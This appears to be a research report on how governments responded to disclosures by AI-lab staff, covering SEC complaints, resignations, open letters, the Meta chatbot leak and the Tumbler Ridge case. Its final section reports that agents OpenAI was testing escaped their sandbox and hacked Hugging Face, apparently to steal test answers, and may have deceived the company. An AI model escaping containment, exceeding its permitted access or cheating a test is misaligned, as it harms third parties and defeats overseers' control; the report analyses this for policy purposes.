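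The senators asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to remove other provisions that could punish staff for speaking publicly, such as limits on selling their equity. The press had reported on these issues before the SEC complaint became public. The senators did not ask about the complaint's more distinctive allegations, that staff needed permission to talk to federal authorities and had to give up whistleblower rewards. They might well have sent much the same letter if nobody had gone to the SEC.

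Grassley's letter is much more closely connected to the complaint. Grassley (2024) began with the SEC filing and asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023. He also asked for copies of any updated agreements and for the basis and outcome of every SEC investigation into the company. These questions clearly draw on the whistleblowers' allegations, and he had received their letter directly from them.

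It is harder to tell whether Grassley needed the publicity to act. His staff first spoke to OpenAI six days after the story appeared, but he had campaigned against restrictive non-disclosure agreements for over a decade and might have written the letter anyway. His office gave the letter to reporters, as fire-alarm theory would predict, since a senator gets little credit for a private inquiry.

All of this was the weakest form of government action. Grassley was the senior Republican on a committee that Democrats controlled, so he could request records but could not issue a subpoena on his own. He introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act ten months after the story. The complaint may have helped inspire it, but so may the open letter and his long interest in the subject.

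The SEC filing led to no publicly known government action. The copy that the whistleblowers gave to Senator Grassley led, with help from the press, to a letter of inquiry within 31 days. Press coverage of OpenAI as a whole led to another letter. In this case, a confidential report to Congress was more effective than one to the SEC, the agency with the clearest legal power.

### Complaints about Microsoft and Google

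Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission on 6 March 2024 about Copilot Designer, the company's AI image generator. He warned that it produced violent and sexualised images, sometimes in response to harmless requests, and that Microsoft presented it as suitable for all ages. He had urged the company to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards.

He published his letter the same day he sent it, so it was not confidential. He had also posted an open letter about the underlying OpenAI model in December 2023, which he said Microsoft's lawyers made him take down. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general. The FTC confirmed receiving his letter. Within days, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts he had complained about, but the FTC has announced no action against the company over his warning.

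Jones had a fairly good case for the FTC, which can act against a company that misleads consumers about the safety of a product. Its staff could have tested his claims by typing the prompts themselves, but this also meant they did not need an insider. Journalists had already reproduced the images, and once Microsoft started to block them, the FTC had less reason to spend time on the case. A warning about an unreleased model would depend far more on what the employee knew.

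Google's case is closer to the OpenAI complaint, because it also used securities law to raise a concern about something other than securities. In early 2026, the press reported that a former Google employee had complained to the SEC about the company's help in 2024 to an Israeli military contractor that was using Google's AI to analyse drone footage. Google's published principles at the time ruled out using its AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms, so the former employee argued that the company had misled investors. Google denied breaking its principles.

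The argument could be useful to other lab staff because, although the SEC doesn't regulate military AI, it can investigate a listed company that tells investors one thing and does another. The argument would be weaker if a company had made no promise, or only one too minor to affect an investor's decision. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, so a similar complaint about later work would have less to rely on.

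No SEC response to the Google complaint is publicly known. The SEC often takes years to bring a case, so the lack of a known response is weak evidence about whether the complaint will succeed. Because the complaint stayed confidential until the press reported it, it is a better test of confidential reporting than Jones's letter.

### Former staff petition two attorneys general

The SEC and the FTC could decline to act on these complaints with little consequence for themselves. In the dispute over OpenAI's corporate structure, however, the company needed two state officials to approve its plans.

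OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which later controlled a for-profit subsidiary. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control and turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and both states' attorneys general supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity".

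On 17 April 2025, more than 30 people sent the two officials a 25-page letter opposing the plan. Nine of them were former OpenAI employees (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*), and the others included law professors and Nobel laureates. *An Open Letter* (Not For Private Gain, 2025) argued that the plan would transfer control of artificial general intelligence from a charity to a for-profit company. The letter was confidential for only six days, until the signatories published it on 23 April.

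OpenAI announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would stay in control. This was 18 days after the former staff wrote and 12 days after they went public, which looks like a quick success.

The attorneys general had started much earlier, however. Delaware's Kathy Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 "in reaction to news" of the planned conversion, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's Rob Bonta described a year-and-a-half investigation, which would put its start in the spring of 2024. Neither announcement credited the former employees. Jennings said OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta.

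Other people were also pressing the officials. Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* describes a petition earlier in April from more than 50 leaders of California nonprofits, and a lawsuit by Elon Musk that some former employees supported. OpenAI sent Bonta a formal reply to the petition, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), in which it accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable work.

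The nonprofit leaders' petition asked that OpenAI compensate the charity properly for what it gave up, while the letter that former employees signed argued that no price could make up for losing control. The attorneys general later preserved part of that control, which fits the letter better than the petition. But Jennings says she had focused on control and safety since her review began, so this is weak evidence that the letter changed her mind.

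Much of the letter compared OpenAI's plan with its leaders' public statements and old emails, and the argument did not depend on secrets. The former employees mainly gave it credibility, because they had worked at the company and had no rival business to promote. That may have mattered to Bonta's office, which had just refused to let Musk sue in the state's name, partly because he owned a competing AI company.

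### What the attorneys general secured

The two attorneys general had bargaining power that a regulator starting a case from nothing lacks. OpenAI had raised over $46 billion since October 2024, and according to Obsolete, investors could reportedly ask for most of it back if the restructuring missed certain deadlines, the earliest at the end of 2025. The attorneys general could have challenged the restructuring in court, and even an unsuccessful case might have delayed it past a deadline.

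They reached agreements with OpenAI in late October 2025, a little over six months after the former staff wrote. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court. The main safety terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- The new corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not profit, when they decide on safety and security.
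- A safety committee of the nonprofit can require safeguards and stop the release of a model, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- Senior executives must be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter, and directors from the nonprofit twice a year.
- The company must publish a report on its mission every year.
- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or of the corporation's mission.

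A San Francisco court handles disputes over the agreement, so its terms bind OpenAI more firmly than a voluntary promise would. The case reached the third rung on the ladder of state action, a formal investigation, but its result resembles a lawsuit settlement. OpenAI's own committee, rather than the state, has the power to stop a model, and the agreement mentions halting releases but not training runs.

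The former staff and their allies got only part of what they wanted. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan but still contrary to the company's charitable mission. The nonprofit lost its day-to-day control of the business and its claim to govern any artificial general intelligence OpenAI developed. But its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, compared with the roughly $30 billion reportedly under discussion in January 2025. The campaigners had asked OpenAI for more detail in a follow-up letter that May (Not For Private Gain, 2025), because an announcement that the nonprofit would stay in control left most of the terms open.

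Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never been known to impose its values on the business. Later evidence partly contradicts this. The campaigners' paper Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and had caused other delays by asking for more information.

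The same update gives reasons for doubt. Every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board, and OpenAI had promised a second independent director within a year but had not yet named one. The campaigners found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. They also could not tell whether the committee knew about OpenAI's earlier containment failures before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

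The attorneys general have kept watching OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into the company in reply to the magazine's public records request. His office later sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any company, not just one that began as a charity.

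That last point limits what staff at other labs can learn from the restructuring case. Google and SpaceXAI have no nonprofit parent for an attorney general to supervise. Even at OpenAI, the two officials had the most leverage while the company needed their agreement, and they would have had less if a warning had reached them a year later.

### Facebook's research reaches Congress and the states

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal research before she left in May 2021. She gave documents to The Wall Street Journal, which began publishing stories based on them on 13 September. That month her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, alleging that Facebook had told investors things its own research contradicted. She also gave documents to Congress. She was anonymous until she appeared on the television programme *60 Minutes* on 3 October.

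Haugen's case combined both routes from the start, because she was already working with a journalist when her lawyers went to the SEC. Her confidential complaints gave her a claim to legal protection and gave officials the documents. The public and other US authorities learned what the documents contained from the Journal's stories.

The SEC has never announced an enforcement action over her complaints. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, told investors in its annual report for 2021 that it faced government investigations and requests relating to a former employee's allegations, but it did not say in the report that the SEC had found any violation. As with OpenAI, the agency may have investigated and closed the matter without announcing it.

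Congress acted fastest, with the leaders of a Senate consumer protection subcommittee announcing an inquiry within days of the first stories. The subcommittee questioned Facebook's head of safety on 30 September, before the public knew Haugen's name, and heard from Haugen herself on 5 October. Two of the senators involved, Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Publicity led to a hearing within three weeks, but the bill had still not become law more than three years after the first stories.

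State attorneys general acted more slowly but went further. On 18 November 2021, about two months after the first stories, a group of them announced an investigation into Instagram's effects on young people and cited the reports on the company's internal research. In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta together in federal court, and eight others and the District of Columbia sued separately. These lawsuits were the fifth rung, reached 25 months after the Journal's first article.

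Haugen's disclosures were probably an important cause of the states' investigation, although state officials were already concerned. In May 2021, before any of her documents appeared, 44 attorneys general had urged Facebook to abandon a planned version of Instagram for children. Her documents gave the officials evidence that the company knew about harms they already suspected. The states then obtained more documents through their own investigation, so the 2023 lawsuits did not rest only on hers.

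The Washington Post mentions Haugen alongside the OpenAI whistleblowers as a technology employee who complained to the SEC. The agency was a reasonable first choice in both cases, but the visible action came from others. That action went further in Haugen's case, and there are several plausible reasons. Many voters have children on Instagram and could see why the research mattered to them, while OpenAI's employment contracts directly affected few voters. The states could also sue Meta under ordinary consumer protection law.

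Few voters would feel the effects of a dangerous training run in the same way. Consumer protection law would help only if the company had misled the public about its models' safety. An employee who could prove this could report it to several authorities and would have reason to tell more than one.

### Rungs, delays and the order of publicity

The SEC received three of these five concerns and has not publicly penalised anyone over them. State attorneys general took the strongest action, either in place of the other authorities or on their own initiative, but both times they already had an interest in the company and a law that covered the problem.

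| Case | Did publicity come first? | What the first authority did | Highest rung reached by any authority | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's employment agreements, 2024 | Partly: the exit agreements were in the news before the SEC complaint | SEC: no announced action | 1. Letter of inquiry, from senators | 21 days after the letter to the SEC's chair; 9 days after its publication |
| Microsoft's image generator, 2024 | Yes: Jones posted an open letter three months before he wrote to the FTC | FTC: confirmed receipt; no announced action | None known | None to measure |
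| Google and an Israeli contractor, reported in 2026 | No, as far as is known | SEC: no announced action | None known | None to measure |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | Yes: the plan was public, and the two offices were already investigating | Attorneys general: continued their reviews and secured binding commitments | 3. Formal investigation, ending in an enforceable agreement | A little over six months after the letter |
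| Facebook's internal research, 2021 | At about the same time | SEC: no announced action | 5. Lawsuit, by state attorneys general | Three weeks to a hearing; 25 months to the lawsuits |

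## Cases that began in public: resignations, open letters and press leaks

Employees who go public, unlike those who complain to the SEC, can't choose which authority will consider their concerns. They depend on whichever officials take an interest, and the responses have varied widely. A senator demanded documents the day after a 2025 leak about Meta's chatbots, but no government is known to have acted after the head of a safety team at Anthropic resigned with a warning in 2026.

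### Two resignations from OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team with company co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The team researched ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and in 2023 OpenAI publicly promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike resigned in May 2024. On 17 May he explained on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

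Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in April after losing trust in its leaders to handle human-level AI responsibly. He went public at about the same time as Leike, and the news site Vox covered both departures in one article.

The first known official response came 66 days after Leike's posts, in a letter of 22 July 2024 from U.S. Senator Brian Schatz and four Senate colleagues. They first asked whether OpenAI would honour the 20% promise, and they cited a Vox article on the resignations and a Fortune article on the unkept promise. This is fairly good evidence that Leike's departure shaped what they asked.

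The letter had no legal force, but Sam Altman responded about ten days later, posting that OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing power to safety efforts across the whole company. This promise was looser than the original, because "safety efforts" can include routine work on current products. The senators had also asked whether the government could test OpenAI's next major model before its release. Altman said in the same post that the company was working on such an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute (renamed CAISI in 2025), and they signed one in late August. The talks had probably begun before the senators wrote.

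Kokotajlo also made a more specific allegation. He told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it. Even so, no authority is known to have followed it up, and none of the senators' 12 questions mentioned it. The test had caused no obvious harm, and skipping a voluntary safety board broke no clear law.

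### Two resignations from Anthropic in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, announced his resignation on X on 9 February 2026. He wrote that the world was "in peril" from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises, and that he had seen how hard it was for people to act on their values.

The letter got a lot of press coverage, but a regulator who wanted to respond would not have known what to investigate. Sharma didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule, describe an incident or ask the government for anything.

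Jacob Coxon's criticism was more pointed when he resigned from Anthropic seven months later. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build AI that improves itself, and that neither was acting responsibly. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that he posted this on 8 September and that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

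Senior staff still at Anthropic then backed him in public. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) treats this support as the main difference from earlier resignations. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more worried.

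Unlike Coxon, Hubinger and Marks could still see what was happening inside the company. Their posts gave officials a stronger reason to worry, but mostly confirmed what staff believe about the future and didn't identify a violation that an agency could pursue.

Coxon testified before the New York City Council on 5 October, 27 days after his posts. The council might have held the hearing anyway because of its AI bills.

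Other officials had acted before Coxon spoke out. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, a California legislative committee had held a hearing on OpenAI's runaway agents on 10 August, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation. On 3 September, five days before Coxon's posts, State Senator Scott Wiener and other lawmakers, including Alex Bores of New York, called for the leading companies to slow down. Anyone who looked only at what governments did in autumn 2026 could easily credit Coxon for a movement that was already under way.

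### "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"

The open letter that Kokotajlo and 12 others published on 4 June 2024 was mostly about the routes staff can use to raise concerns. Eleven of the 13 had worked at OpenAI or still did, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

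The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough for AI, because it focuses on illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away vested equity to punish it.
- It will set up an anonymous process for raising concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
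- It will let current and former staff raise concerns openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks in public after other processes have failed.

The letter was therefore a public request for a better confidential reporting channel. Its authors wanted the right to go public mainly as a fallback until an adequate anonymous process existed.

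The signatories addressed their open letter to companies rather than governments, but officials still responded. Forty-eight days after the letter, five senators cited The New York Times' article about the group and asked OpenAI about its procedures for raising concerns. On 17 September 2024, 105 days after the letter, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on AI with insiders as witnesses. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the letter, testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

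The hearing put this serious security claim on the official record, but it led to no known investigation. The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, had proposed a licensing system for advanced AI a year earlier, so they already wanted witnesses who would say that the companies could not police themselves.

### More than 1,000 employees ask for a way to slow AI

The much larger letter "Pacing the Frontier" came from a different kind of group, which included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior people at Google and Meta. It had 1,134 signatories when it appeared on 28 July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. By early September it had more than 1,300.

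The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to slow down in case AI began to improve faster than people could understand or control it. News reports often described the letter as a call for a slowdown, but as Stan points out, the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

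OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the letter. It is poor evidence about whistleblowing because the signatories took little risk and mostly agreed with their employers. Officials who read it learned what the industry was willing to accept, but nothing that a company wanted to hide.

The companies' support might still have made it easier for governments to act, since politicians who want to regulate an industry usually have to fight it. OpenAI told CNN that it hoped to contribute to work on pacing led by the US government, according to a statement reproduced in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, wrote beside his signature that he would also like the labs to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

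It is hard to credit the letter with any particular government action. Wiener, Bores and others came closest to its content when they called for a slowdown 37 days later, but that was a political statement and used no official power. The week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked another company. Officials who acted in August or September could have been responding to the hack, the letter or both, and they mostly talked about the hack. Ro Khanna, a member of Congress from California, told Mission Local that he wanted a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the training method he blamed for the incident.

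### Meta's rules for chatbots

On 14 August 2025, Reuters published a story by Jeff Horwitz about "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The document permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Reuters did not identify who supplied the document, although it most likely came from someone who worked at Meta.

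| Date in 2025 | Response | Days after the story |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Senator Josh Hawley announces an investigation and demands documents | 1 |
| 19 August | Other senators write to Meta | 5 |
| 25 August | 44 state attorneys general write to AI companies | 11 |
| 11 September | The FTC orders seven companies to provide information | 28 |

Hawley's request was unusually detailed for something written in a day. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Hawley (2025) asked Mark Zuckerberg for every draft of the standards, which he could request by name because the leaked document had a title. He also asked for the company's risk reviews, what it had told regulators, and documents showing who had approved the rules. He gave Meta until 19 September and told it to preserve relevant records immediately.

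Hawley also chaired the subcommittee that would investigate, whereas Senator Chuck Grassley was in the minority when he wrote to OpenAI in 2024. A chairman's request is still a letter of inquiry, but the company knows that he is much more likely than a minority senator to be able to follow it with a subpoena.

The other letters also drew on the leak. The second letter to Meta (U.S. Senate, 2025) cites the Reuters story by title and date. *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (Tennessee Attorney General's Office, 2025) presents the states' letter as a response to the "disturbing revelations" about Meta. The attorneys general issued more of a threat than a set of questions, telling the companies that they would answer for it if they knowingly harmed children. They also admitted that governments had been too slow to deal with social media, which may explain some of their hurry.

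The FTC used more power than any of these officials. It issued orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it require companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of anything. Companies must comply, so the orders are equivalent to a subpoena, the fourth rung on the ladder of state action. Lennett (2025), in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*, stresses that the agency was not pursuing a specific enforcement case.

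The leak only partly explains those orders. The FTC sent them to Alphabet, OpenAI, Snap and others as well as Meta, and they covered how companies test and limit companion chatbots. DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025) notes that FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a study of how these bots affect children. The leak probably brought the study forward or made it easier to approve.

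Godoy (2025) reported alarm in both parties, and some of the senators had been waiting for evidence like this. Edward Markey had urged Meta in 2023 to keep its chatbots away from minors, and in a new letter he quoted the leaked rules as proof that he had been right. A politician whose warnings have been ignored for two years has good reason to respond quickly when someone leaks evidence that supports them.

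Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 16 September, where parents described how chatbots had harmed their children. In late October he and Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. By then parents had become the main witnesses, and the leaked document was only one of several pieces of evidence.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. Ten days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over posts that included scenarios of gun violence. Fortune (2026), citing the Journal, reported that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities and that the company had decided not to.

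Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, contacted OpenAI that weekend. On Monday 23 February he announced that he had called its senior safety staff to a meeting in Ottawa the next day (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. mass shooting, minister says*, 2026). This was a request with no more power than a letter of inquiry, although headlines called it a summons. Nothing suggests that Solomon could have forced the company to come.

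OpenAI came anyway. Two days after the meeting, O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, promised Solomon in writing that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at spotting banned users who open new accounts, and keep revising its criteria for reporting users (O'Leary, 2026). She said the company had already loosened those criteria and would report the June account to police if it found it today. She also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

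Written promises came six days after the news story, which is very fast. But no government heard what OpenAI's staff knew until about eight months after they first argued about the account, and by then eight people were dead. The staff had been debating whether to report it quietly, by calling the police. A confidential report in June 2025 was the only kind of disclosure that could have come in time, though it might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI says it saw no credible and imminent plan.

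The case also shows that two disclosures of the same facts can reach different parts of a government. After the shooting but before the Journal's story, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, who needed the information for a criminal investigation. Solomon, who was responsible for AI policy, learned of the ban from the press.

A new law has taken much longer. On 10 June, 110 days after the story, the Government of Canada (2026) introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. The bill would require chatbot companies to be open about when they report a user who intends to harm someone. A new Digital Safety Commission could audit companies, order them to comply and fine them.

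The bill would not require companies to report anyone. After learning what OpenAI had known, British Columbia had asked for a law requiring companies to tell police about violent content, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained that the bill did not include this requirement, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). A company could therefore comply with the new rule by publishing a high threshold for reporting and following it.

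In September, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had vividly described to the attacker how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. Solomon's office said he had not known about these conversations (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT interactions*). OpenAI had evidently left a good deal out of its account of what went wrong, and a meeting without legal powers had not uncovered it. Sharma then asked for a change to the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable. On 29 September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would deal with AI safety that autumn, but *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (CityNews, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or something new.

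### Why two leaks got an answer within days

| Disclosure | First official step | Delay | Highest rung linked to it | Identifiable victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike's and Kokotajlo's resignations, May 2024 | Letter from five senators | 66 days | 1. Letter of inquiry | None, apart from staff who risked losing equity |
| "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | The same letter | 48 days | 2. Hearing, after 105 days | The same staff |
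| Meta's chatbot rules, August 2025 | Letter from Hawley | 1 day | 4. Compulsory orders from the FTC, after 28 days | Children who used the chatbots |
| Sharma's resignation, February 2026 | None known | None to measure | None known | None |
| Tumbler Ridge account, February 2026 | Solomon's call to OpenAI | 1 or 2 days | 1. Equivalent to a letter of inquiry; a bill after 110 days | Eight people killed |
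| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | None clearly tied to it | None to measure | None clearly tied to it | None |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | New York City Council hearing | 27 days | 2. Hearing | None |

Both fast cases involved victims whom voters could easily picture, as fire-alarm theory would predict. A large audience alone did not bring as fast a response. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people, but the first official step took nearly four weeks and came from a city council.

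In almost every case that got a response, an official already wanted to act. Markey, Hawley and Holyoak had all taken an interest in chatbots or AI before the Meta leak, and New York's council had its bills ready before Coxon resigned. But Wiener had been trying to regulate frontier AI since early 2024, and he did not get a law that year, even after the resignations in May. A motivated official seems nearly necessary for a response, but not enough to make it fast.

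Existing law made less difference to how quickly governments responded than to what happened next. Canada had no rule that clearly required OpenAI to report the account, yet Solomon was on the phone within two days. But he could only ask for answers, and his government then had to write a bill. The FTC already had the power to demand answers and used it within a month.

Both leaks also contained a specific fact that the company quickly confirmed. Meta admitted that the document was real, and OpenAI admitted that it had banned the account. Officials could therefore ask for an explanation without first verifying the leaks. Leike's complaint about computing power was specific too, and it became the senators' first question. The warnings from Sharma and Coxon were mainly judgments about where the industry was heading, which no company could confirm or deny.

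There are too few cases to separate these explanations. The Meta and Tumbler Ridge stories each had victims, motivated officials and confirmed facts. Both were also leaks rather than resignations, and journalists choose to publish leaks that already have those features. Kokotajlo's claim about the tests in India is the closest thing to a control, because it was specific and the company confirmed it, but it involved no victims. It got no known response, which suggests that victims matter a great deal.

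A researcher who warns about a future catastrophe can disclose a specific, checkable fact and look for an official who is already interested, but she cannot point to anyone the catastrophe has harmed.

### Whether resignations work slowly

Defenders of public resignations could object that counting official steps misses the main effect of the resignations. They could argue that each departure makes the danger a little more believable to journalists, voters and legislators. When a government acts years later, it is then acting on opinions that the resignations helped to form, even though nobody traces the law back to a post on X in 2024.

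A table that records a 66-day delay and a letter of inquiry leaves out much of what Kokotajlo's resignation led to. His influence grew after he left OpenAI. In April 2025 he and several co-authors published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario of how AI might escape human control, and the following month US Vice President JD Vance told The New York Times that he had read it. In October 2026, two and a half years after Kokotajlo resigned, New York's council subpoenaed him.

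Legislation is a better test because it can be compared with what staff asked for. "A Right to Warn" complained that whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct but not of dangers that break no law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced 11 months later, would cover such dangers to the public. California's SB 53 also covers them, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, much as the letter had asked. Other industries already had such laws, but both measures match the letter closely enough to suggest that legislators took it into account.

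American legislators adopted only part of what the letter proposed, though. Its last principle would have protected staff who take confidential information to the public when every other process has failed, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill includes that protection. Legislators responded to a public campaign by strengthening confidential reporting channels and left public disclosure as risky as before.

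The resignations seem to have done much less to persuade legislators that AI itself is dangerous. SB 1047, Wiener's first attempt, would have required frontier developers to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths, submit to annual audits and be able to shut their models down. Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote in support of it in August 2024, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies did the same in September. Three months after Leike resigned, eight members of Congress from California opposed the bill and called its concerns "hypothetical". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it at the end of September.

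Two years later, legislators were talking very differently, but the reason they gave was that OpenAI's agents had hacked a company. Newsom's order to widen incident reporting referred to the hackings. Wiener told Mission Local that the people who had dismissed his warnings as science fiction were wrong, and that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Khanna and his colleague Zoe Lofgren still said they did not regret opposing the bill.

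Defenders of resignations can fairly reply that legislators don't list everything that influenced them. Neither the Government of Canada's backgrounder to Bill C-34 nor its news release mentions Tumbler Ridge, yet the bill's rule on reporting thresholds deals with exactly the question that the leak raised. The law firm BLG (2026) explicitly connects the two. If official papers can omit a mass shooting that dominated the news four months earlier, they can also omit a researcher's resignation that influenced legislators.

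Resignations may also have prepared people to take the hacks seriously. By July 2026, legislators had heard warnings from former staff for two years that AI systems might escape control. When one did, legislators already had an explanation, and several of those former staff were available as witnesses. The hearings of 2026 plausibly came sooner as a result, but there is no way to measure how much sooner.

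A researcher who wants a better whistleblower law can reasonably hope that her resignation will contribute to one in a year or two. But a researcher who believes that a model now in training is dangerous needs an official to act within months, and none of the four resignations got a government to do more than ask questions in that time.

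## The OpenAI agent incidents of 2026: a reporting law and public disclosure side by side

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. Within four months, two states had subpoenaed OpenAI and California had sued it. California already had a confidential reporting law for AI incidents, SB 53, but state officials said it did not cover this one. The hack is therefore a rare chance to compare a reporting law with publicity, although none of the known disclosures came from an employee acting alone.

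### How the hack became public

OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. Agents running on two models, one unreleased, escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

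Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI named its own models as the cause on 21 July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had shut the attack down on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed. OpenAI says it also contacted law enforcement and other authorities. Some officials therefore heard about the hack in confidence, but the public doesn't know what the FBI did with the information.

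If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI's 15-day deadline would probably have fallen after 21 July, by which time the company had already published the main facts. A reporting law can't give early warning of something the company has missed.

### Why the hack fell outside SB 53

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the hack with SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident. They concluded that three did not apply, because each requires serious harm:

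- Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The agents compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's, but nobody is known to have been hurt.
- A catastrophic risk must come true and cause mass harm. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.
- Loss of control over a model describes the hack well, but it also counts only if someone dies or suffers an injury.

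The remaining category is deception, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena found it uncertain whether the agents had deceived OpenAI at all, and whether their behavior met either condition.

The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which might count as deceiving the company. But they might just have used every available means to solve the task, and in July outsiders didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

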